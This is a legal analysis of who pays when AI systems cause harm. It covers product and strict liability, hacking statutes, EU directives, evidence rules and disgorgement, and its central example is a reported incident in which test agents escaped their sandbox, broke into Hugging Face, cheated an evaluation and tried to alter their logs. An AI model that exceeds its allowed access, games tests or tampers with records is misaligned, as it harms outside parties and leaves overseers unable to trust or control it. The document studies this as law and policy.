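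In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the company should have disclosed a danger and that a warning would have prevented the harm. Nobody can know for certain what a user would have done if warned, so some courts presume that the user would have followed the warning. Warnings do less to protect people who weren't using the product. Hugging Face, for example, would have had no chance to act on a warning printed on OpenAI's product.

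American courts developed product liability for physical goods and disagree about whether it covers software. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app was a product. In litigation over social media and young people, a federal judge in California held in 2023 that certain design features of the platforms were products or parts of products. A California state judge hearing similar cases held that year that the platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims continue.

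*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major tort case about a chatbot built on a large language model. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots, since a design may be harmful because of what it leads the chatbot to write.

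On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the judge did not decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death. The ruling may influence other judges, but it does not bind them.

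In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI alleges in its answer that he was already mentally ill. The dispute shows that causation can be difficult to prove even with a full written record of what the chatbot told the user. A court can use the transcript to judge whether ChatGPT behaved badly, but the transcript doesn't establish what the boy would have done without it.

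The table gives the position of these and other cases in the summer of 2026, going by the filings and reports that Ramakrishnan cites.

| Case | Main allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Chatbots contributed to a boy's suicide. | Judge denied most of the motion to dismiss, May 2025; parties agreed to settle, January 2026; no finding of liability |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a boy's suicide. | Complaint, August 2025; OpenAI's answer, November 2025 |
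| Seven further suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT drove users to suicide or caused them serious psychological harm. | Complaints, 6 November 2025 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation* | ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. | Complaint, December 2025 |
| *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* | The chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of a woman without her consent. | Amended complaint, January 2026 |

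*First County Bank* may be the most informative of these cases on harm to people other than the user. The person talking to ChatGPT was the victim's son, who then killed her. A ruling on the merits would show how far a developer's duty extends beyond its own customers.

Even if every state accepted that AI models are products, the claimant would still need to show that the model was sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan lists several kinds of harm that product liability would therefore miss. Someone might steal a model from the developer's servers, or a foreign government might intercept it on the way to official safety tests. A developer might give a copy to an outside tester whose staff include a criminal. Product liability probably doesn't cover a model that a developer, without a commercial motive, publishes for anyone to download. Nor does it cover harm from a model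 that a company uses internally.

The Hugging Face break-in resulted from internal testing, so product liability is a poor fit for it even if courts decide that software is a product. Senator Hawley has said that AI agents should be treated as products, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, but that classification alone would not have given Hugging Face a claim.

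### Abnormally dangerous activities

The strict liability that makes a demolition firm pay for a neighbour's cracked wall applies only to a small class of "abnormally dangerous" activities. The usual modern test comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of case law, called Restatements, carry great weight in court. Under its most recent Restatement on the subject, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives meets both conditions. Driving does not qualify because it is in common usage, even though it kills far more people.

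A claimant could argue that AI development belongs in this class because a serious risk remains even when the developer takes every reasonable precaution. That argument is respectable for frontier AI in general, but less persuasive for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not taken some obvious precautions. The stronger the evidence that guardrails would have stopped the agents, the more the case looks like ordinary negligence.

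Whether an activity is in common usage depends heavily on how the court describes it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and fewer still run thousands of agents in hacking tests with safeguards turned off. A claimant would prefer a narrow description.

But an activity can be in common usage even if very few companies do it. The Restatement gives the example of supplying electricity or gas. One company may own all the wires in a town, but the wires run everywhere and most residents are connected to them. A developer whose chatbot serves a large part of the population could argue that operating its public models is also in common usage. It would have more trouble arguing this about an unreleased prototype, which gives the public no direct benefit.

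Ramakrishnan opposes putting AI development in this class even where the test might allow it. He imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, the university should perhaps pay, but a broad rule of strict liability would also reach the developer. Developers might then refuse to supply models for useful work. His objection is strongest against liability for what other people do with a model. He finds a stronger case for a narrow strict liability rule covering a model's own malfunctions, though he thinks courts could get most of the benefit by adapting negligence. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the current requirement to prove negligence is one of the law's two main shortcomings.

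Hugging Face would in any case have to show physical harm, which again depends on whether its servers suffered property damage. Liu reports that Ohm urged the Senate subcommittee to consider strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule would probably not have covered Hugging Face either.

### An employer's liability for its agents

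Under vicarious liability, an employer generally pays for the torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the injured person can sue the delivery company. Some scholars have proposed extending this rule to companies that use AI agents, so that an injured person would not have to prove fault in the company's own decisions.

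Extending an employer's liability for its employees to AI agents is harder than the word "agent" suggests, because in law an agent is a person or an organisation that acts for someone else. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and an AI system can't commit one because it has no legal personality. A court could treat the system as if it had committed a tort, but would then need to decide how a reasonable AI system behaves. It might compare the system with a competent human or with other models on the market, and the two comparisons could give opposite results. Ramakrishnan thinks difficulties of this kind are serious and prefers to develop the law of negligence.

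A court might also ask whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing their job. Under the traditional test, an employee acts within the scope of the job only if the conduct is meant, at least partly, to serve the employer. The agents' conduct seems to fail this test, because they were trying to cheat on an evaluation that OpenAI wanted to be accurate. California courts take a broader view and consider whether the misconduct was a foreseeable risk of the business. Unauthorised intrusion is a fairly foreseeable risk of training software to break into computers.

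A claimant can avoid the debate by suing the company for its own carelessness. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, made this point at a congressional panel in October. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. A California statute enacted in 2025 also bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but the claimant still has to prove every part of the claim.

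### Hacking law and human intent

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, the obvious law to apply would be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. It creates criminal offences and lets some victims sue. Ohm told the senators that the published accounts of the break-in, with "AI agent" replaced by "OpenAI employee", "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

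The substitution also shows why the CFAA fits such cases badly. Its central offences require intentional or knowing conduct, and the Justice Department advises prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who enters a stranger's computer usually knows that he has no permission, but as far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for a charge in such cases.

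Other lawyers think the statute may still apply. Elimu Kajunju, who practises privacy and AI law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can claim ignorance. Once agents have broken out several times, he says, developers know what their systems can do. That would help a prosecutor in a later case. But a court might require something close to knowledge that the agents are entering a particular computer, rather than just knowledge that they might break into one somewhere.

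Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, rely on a part of the CFAA that covers reckless damage. They argue that a company may be reckless if it disables safeguards and then sets a powerful model to find security flaws in an environment with some connection to the internet. But the offence requires a person to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly" cause damage. This weakens the theory, because recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the unauthorised access.

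The same lawyers cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers. He had not meant to do so much damage, but he had written the program to get into computers he had no right to use. They also cite a 2021 case in which a court allowed a claim over a software update that Porsche had sent to its customers' cars. Porsche chose to send that update, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as the target when the company set its agents a hacking test. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder.

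A civil suit under the CFAA would let Hugging Face recover some purely financial losses, for which a negligence claim is weakest. Hugging Face would still have to prove a violation, including the required intent. The statute also bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and OpenAI would surely argue that a complaint about badly contained agents is such a claim.

California's computer-access law, on which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology based its September lawsuit, is slightly more helpful to an injured person. It covers someone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer to be accessed, as well as someone who accesses it directly. But the person must still have acted "knowingly", which leaves much the same problem.

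According to Liu, Ohm testified that state negligence and product-liability claims were possible routes, along with federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. A regulator bringing an unfair-practices case does not have to show that anyone intended a break-in. But victims cannot sue under the federal unfair-practices law themselves, so they depend on the Federal Trade Commission to act. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to developers and operators of AI agents.

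### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. American judges disagree about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and member states must write its rules into national law. It excludes free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

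The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider how a system's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker that keeps control of its software through updates can be liable for defects that arise after the sale. It can't reduce what it owes the victim because a third party, such as a hacker who exploited the defect, contributed to the damage. Makers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. Frontier developers may well invoke this defence, since their own researchers are often surprised by what new models do.

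In theory, this is a better position than an American claimant has, and the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions also make proof easier. A family in the Raines' position would not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, but they might still have to argue over whether the directive covers what it said, because the preamble states that information is not a product. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is information or evidence of defective software, much as the judge in *Garcia* separated the app from the ideas expressed in it.

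The directive covers fewer claimants and kinds of harm. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss. Hugging Face could not claim under it because it is a company. As far as is known, OpenAI also had not marketed the prototype in the EU or put it into service there.

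In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have left the basic rules on fault to each country but made it easier for victims of AI systems, including businesses, to obtain evidence and prove causation. In its 2025 work programme, published that February, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider whether to propose something else. Opponents had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act, the EU's main law on the safety of AI systems, made another set of rules unnecessary. The Commission was also promising at the time to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, objected to the withdrawal.

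Without that directive, a European company whose systems an AI agent has broken into must rely on the fault rules of whichever country's law applies. These rules differ a good deal on recovery of pure economic loss, the issue that would cause Hugging Face the most trouble in America. French law has no general bar on such recovery in a fault claim, while German law usually requires injury to a protected interest such as health or property, the breach of a protective statute, or intentional and immoral harm.

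## Proving responsibility when decisions are fast and opaque

Even when a law covers the harm, a claimant has to show a court what went wrong inside the company. American stock-market regulators faced this problem after 1 August 2012, when software at the brokerage Knight Capital made about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

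Knight used a program called a router to split share orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function afterwards. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.

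When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders started the old function, which kept trading because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but those servers then began to malfunction too.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its case against Knight Capital under the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, including ones that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset capital limit. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, explains how the fault arose but does not reconstruct each trade. The SEC based its findings of violations on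 the controls that Knight lacked.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Staff watched the firm's positions on a screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check new code on the router, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong, which the SEC treated as a separate violation.

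The SEC also pointed to warnings that Knight had missed. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a drill. It fixed that system without checking whether others could fail in a similar way. In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff similarly repaired the service that the agents had taken over and restarted the tests two days later.

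The SEC had little trouble establishing intent. It found that Knight had broken the rule "willfully", which in securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule. A prosecutor using the federal hacking statute against an AI developer would have to prove much more. The SEC also knew who had placed the orders. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge tested them.

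Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost in the market, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The trading loss must have deterred Knight, and any competitor that read about it, far more than these sanctions did. But Knight had stood to lose that money all along, and it still had not required a second person to check the installation, which would have cost very little. When the rule came in, its compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they were adequate, without considering that the router might malfunction. Neither the prospect of a huge loss nor the rule protects a company from a failure that nobody there has thought of.

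A penalty of this size would be a much weaker deterrent for an AI developer whose agents break into someone else's computers. Knight lost its own money, whereas most of the direct damage in July 2026 was to Hugging Face. Even Knight did not bear the whole cost of its error, because its trades moved share prices and some other traders got worse prices as a result. The $12 million went to the Treasury, and the penalty order gave those traders no compensation.

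### What American courts let a claimant infer

An injured person can ask a court to make the defendant hand over evidence. In American lawsuits this process is called discovery, and it lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, unless the request is disproportionate or the material is legally privileged. Discovery can work against AI companies. In the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to produce 20 million anonymised conversations.

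Getting that far can be difficult. If the defendant asks the court to dismiss the case, the claimant must have alleged enough facts to make the claim plausible, and someone who can't see inside the company may not know them. Hugging Face could take its facts from OpenAI's incident report, but the victim of an incident that a developer has kept quiet would have much less to put in a complaint.

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong. The judges held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and that the flour dealer had to explain the accident. American courts use the same doctrine, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In most states, the jury may infer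 negligence from the accident but does not have to.

Hugging Face could argue that a software test doesn't normally end in a break-in at another company unless someone has been careless about containing it. OpenAI controlled the sandbox, the agents and the safeguards, so the argument is strong. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because chatbots make mistakes even when their developers take care, and a customer may have changed the chatbot's instructions. The doctrine relies on common experience of how accidents happen, and there may be little such experience with new AI systems.

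A claimant can also rely on a safety statute to set the standard of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required was negligence in itself, unless there was an excuse. Some states treat such a breach only as evidence of negligence, and California presumes negligence but lets the defendant justify its conduct. Under all these approaches, the legislature must have meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had failed to provide the pens that the law required for animals on deck, and the sea washed a cargo of sheep overboard. He did not have to pay, because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading.

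California's frontier AI act, SB 53, could supply a standard of this kind, since it requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. However, the legislature was concerned with catastrophes, which it defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A developer sued over one stolen database could argue, as the shipowner did, that the law was meant to prevent a different kind of harm.

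Even under strict liability, the claimant must show that this defendant's system caused the harm, which Hugging Face could not have done before OpenAI came forward. Courts have occasionally helped a claimant who could narrow the cause down to a few suspects. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third, who couldn't tell whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each shooter prove that he was not responsible. But both had been careless, and one of them had certainly fired the shot. After an attack by an unidentified AI agent, the suspects could include every company and criminal with access to a capable model.

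### Presumptions in the European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further in helping claimants who lack inside information. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to the public consultation had called the burden of proof an obstacle. The directive leaves that burden with the claimant but lightens it in two articles.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. This is a bigger change for countries such as Germany, where courts order much less disclosure than American courts do. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect the confidentiality of trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter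 if the evidence consisted of millions of lines of agent logs. The defendant can ask for evidence from the claimant on similar terms.

Article 10 lets the court presume a defect, a causal link or both.

| Provision | What the claimant has to establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9. | The product was defective. |
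| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. | The product was defective. |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. | The product was defective. |
| Article 10(3) | The product was defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect. | The defect caused the damage. |
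| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely. | The product was defective, the defect caused the damage, or both. |

Article 10(4) is the most useful to someone injured by an AI system, since technical complexity is one of the difficulties it mentions. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug to a user, who takes it and falls ill. Even if experts can't explain why the model gave that answer, the court can presume a defect if the user shows that one is likely. How much this helps depends on the country. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes the claim significantly easier to prove. In Ireland, where a civil claimant only needs to show that something is more likely than not, the presumption may change little.

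Article 10(5) lets the defendant rebut any of these presumptions, which is easier for a company with good records. The company must also prove any defence it raises under Article 11, including that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Article 16 gives the injured person three years to sue, starting only when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. That protects someone who needs a long time to identify the developer, although Article 17 ends most claims ten years after the product went on the market.

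### The records an AI case needs

To trace harm to a particular company, a claimant needs logs showing which commands the agents ran, which computers they contacted and when. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker from its own records, so the developer's logs are essential. Those logs are reliable only if the developer stores the master copy where the agents can't change it.

An expert testing what went wrong needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and a list of the safeguards that were on at the time. Developers update and withdraw models often, so the version that caused the harm may be gone by the time of trial. Even the same version can respond differently to the same request, so the expert might have to run it hundreds of times to estimate how often it fails.

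Many models also write out their reasoning as they work. These reasoning traces can show that an agent was trying to cheat on a test or had noticed that it was outside its sandbox. They need careful reading because they may leave out what really led to an action. Courts are more familiar with evidence about people, such as alerts, staff messages and incident reports. These records show what the company knew and what it did next, which is central to a negligence case.

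California's SB 53 requires developers to produce or keep some documents about their conduct, but almost no technical records. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. The act does not require them to keep agent logs, old model versions or reasoning traces.

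The act also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophe has happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

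*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in might seem to fit that exception, since agents had tried to alter their logs. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the act, considers the lack of coverage a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the act by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

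The act exempts the incident reports from public-records requests, so an injured person can't obtain them from the state. From 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. A court could probably still order the developer to produce its own copy in discovery. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities, and such an employee could be a claimant's best witness.

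Only the Attorney General can enforce these reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As under the Market Access Rule, a missing document can be a violation even if no accident has happened. In September 2026, for example, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

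New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor as explaining that the 72 hours start once the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that misreads an alert, as OpenAI did in June 2026, might therefore not have to report the incident for weeks. Outside auditors might catch such a mistake, but the final version of the act dropped the requirement for them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

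The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the technical records. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems must log events automatically, and the companies responsible must keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure. An unreleased prototype in a hacking test would probably fall outside the rules.

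### Whether liability makes companies write less down

All these methods of proof give a company a reason to have fewer documents. An engineer's memo about a weakness may help to prevent an accident, but after one it is the best evidence that the company knew about the weakness. The same is true of published safety research, since a developer that describes how its agents escape from sandboxes can hardly claim later that such an escape was unforeseeable.

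The best evidence that companies avoid creating records claimants could use against them comes from investigations of cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others who deal with such attacks. Companies often let a lawyer run the investigation, because American law may then keep the investigators' work out of a later lawsuit. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One said that claimants fight hard to get such reports, so "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'"

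Several lawyers became more cautious after a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. One estimated that investigators wrote reports in 75% of his cases before the ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. Lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, and restricted who inside the company could read the findings. They were more willing to commission a report when an attack had succeeded despite good security. The reports that exist may therefore make companies look more careful than they are.

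Schwarcz and his colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these habits are. They also didn't measure whether companies that went without a report suffered more attacks later. Still, the lawyers were describing their own practice, and their accounts don't flatter them. There is no comparable study of AI developers. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents did not cover the quality of the safeguards, which would be central to a negligence claim, but no public evidence shows that they were left out for fear of lawsuits.

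Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law keep the papers of an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer ran it, so that companies would have no reason to put lawyers in charge of engineers. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. An AI developer, for example, could have to give claimants the logs and the model version but could keep its engineers' frank discussion of how to do better private. Claimants would lose some useful documents, such as a memo admitting that a safeguard had been too weak.

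Aviation already has a similar system. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

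NASA has received about two million reports under the scheme, so the protection clearly persuades people to come forward. It is harder to tell how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons in the same period. The protection also leaves crash victims free to sue. They can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report in a damages case, but they can use factual material from the investigation, and airliners must carry flight recorders. A similar scheme for frontier AI would have trouble keeping reports anonymous, because there are so few developers that the details of an incident would often identify the company.

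Strict liability also weakens a developer's reason to avoid creating written records. If the developer has to pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, a memo showing that it knew about the danger hurts its defence less. Such a memo would still matter for punitive damages, and it might help to prove causation.

Under the federal rules, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them or lets them be lost to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to it, or even decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

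Courts apply these penalties unevenly. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, the judge found that Google had let employees decide whether to save chat messages that its system otherwise deleted after 24 hours. He told the jury in 2023 that it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won. In the government's case over Google's search business, another judge criticised the same practice in 2024 but imposed no sanction, since he had found Google liable anyway.

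These penalties apply only to records that existed and that the company had a duty to keep, so they don't cover a lawyer who tells investigators not to write a report. They also work poorly when an AI agent deletes its own logs, because the harshest ones require intent to deprive the other side of evidence, and the company may have had none. A law requiring developers to keep tamper-proof copies would avoid the question of intent, because the state could penalise a developer for the missing logs alone, as the SEC penalised Knight for its incomplete paperwork.

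## Restitution and the surrender of gains

Damages repay the claimant's loss, but a company can profit from a wrong that causes its victim almost no loss. In *Raven Red Ash Coal Co. v. Ball* (1946), a Virginia mining company had permission to run a railway across a man's land to carry coal from one tract, but it also carried coal from other tracts. The landowner admitted that the extra traffic did him no harm, apart from occasionally keeping him off the land while it passed. A jury still awarded him $500, and the appeal court upheld the sum as a fair value for the benefit the company had taken.

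The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that old case in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), its latest decision on when a wrongdoer must give up profits. Civil restitution and disgorgement both depend on the defendant's gain, while criminal restitution repays the victims' losses.

### Where loss and gain come apart

Suppose a developer wants medical scans to train a model, and collecting them lawfully would cost $6 million. It copies a hospital's scans instead. The hospital still has its scans and loses only $200,000 in staff time. If the hospital sues for damages, the developer pays $200,000 and is still $5.8 million better off. If the developer has to surrender its gain, it pays $6 million and has gained nothing by copying.

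The comparison is reversed for the $4 million precaution in the earlier example, which cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A company that skips it gains $4 million. If the court can take only that gain, and only after an accident, the company's expected payment is 2% of $4 million, or $80,000.

| | Company's gain | Victims' loss | Expected bill for repaying the loss | Expected bill for surrendering the gain |
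|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the scans | $6m | $200,000 | $200,000 | $6m |
| Skipping the precaution | $4m | $1bn if there is an accident | $20m, or $10m more than with the precaution | $80,000 |

These figures are for cases in which the victims always sue and win. Damages do not deter the copying, nor does having to surrender the gain deter skipping the precaution.

Taking the gain is also useful when nobody can measure the loss. It is hard to say how much a woman loses when a company trains a face-recognition system on her holiday photographs, but the company's accounts may show what the system earned. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), a Kentucky man showed tourists around a cave, a third of which lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and had lost nothing, but the court gave him a third of the profits.

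However, surrendering the gain only puts a wrongdoer back where it started. If the developer has an even chance of getting away with copying the scans, it keeps $3 million on average. A court awarding damages might correct for this by multiplying the award, but judges who order disgorgement under the traditional rules can't take more than the profit, because the excess would be a penalty.

Polinsky and Shavell pointed out another problem in 1994: small mistakes about the gain can matter a great deal. Suppose a company gains $6 million from an act that does $500 million of harm, and a court orders it to pay back the gain but values it at $5.9 million. The company keeps $100,000 and has a reason to do it again. If the company had to pay for the harm instead, and the court underestimated that by $100,000, it would still owe $499.9 million.

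The Hugging Face break-in did far more harm than it benefited OpenAI. The company earned nothing from the intrusion, which also spoiled its own test. Its gain was at most the time it saved by not stopping its experiments after the June alert. A court that made OpenAI surrender only this gain would do little to discourage another such incident.

### From *Kokesh* to *Sripetch*

Congress created the SEC in the 1930s but did not give it power to seek money from wrongdoers. Starting in the 1970s, the agency persuaded lower courts to order disgorgement under their powers in equity, the branch of law in which judges grant remedies such as injunctions when damages are inadequate. By the 2010s, courts often ordered defendants to surrender more than they had gained, and the SEC sent much of the money to the Treasury.

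*Kokesh v. SEC* (2017) concerned Charles Kokesh, an investment adviser who had taken $34.9 million from funds he managed. He took almost $30 million of it more than five years before the SEC sued, which was outside the federal time limit for penalties. The SEC argued that disgorgement had no time limit. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the five-year limit applied because disgorgement, as the SEC was using it, worked as a penalty. The Court did not decide whether courts could order disgorgement in SEC cases at all.

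The Court answered that question in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and Xin Wang had raised money from foreign investors for a cancer treatment centre they never built. Hamodia's *Supreme Court Narrows Power of SEC to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2020) reports that a judge had ordered them to pay $27 million, although he found they had gained only about $8 million. The Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the SEC's power to seek disgorgement as "equitable relief", within the traditional limits of equity. The agency could take only net profits, after legitimate expenses, and the award had to be for the victims. Six months later Congress added the word "disgorgement" to the SEC's statute and set time limits of five or ten years, depending on the violation.

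In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, cannot obtain money under a provision that lets it ask a court for a "permanent injunction". The agency had relied on that provision for decades, and had used it to win a $1.27 billion order against Scott Tucker, a payday lender whose companies misled borrowers about what their loans would cost. The FTC can still obtain money for consumers, but unless a company broke a formal FTC rule, the agency must usually win an administrative case first and then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show if AI agents broke into a company without anyone's knowledge.

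Ongkaruck Sripetch took part in fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 cheap stocks. In some of the schemes, he and his associates bought shares, promoted them until the price rose and then sold them. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million. The trial court ordered him to repay more than $3 million, including interest (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds broad reading of SEC authority to recoup ill-gotten gains*). Sripetch argued that there were no victims to receive an award because the SEC had not proved that any investor lost money.

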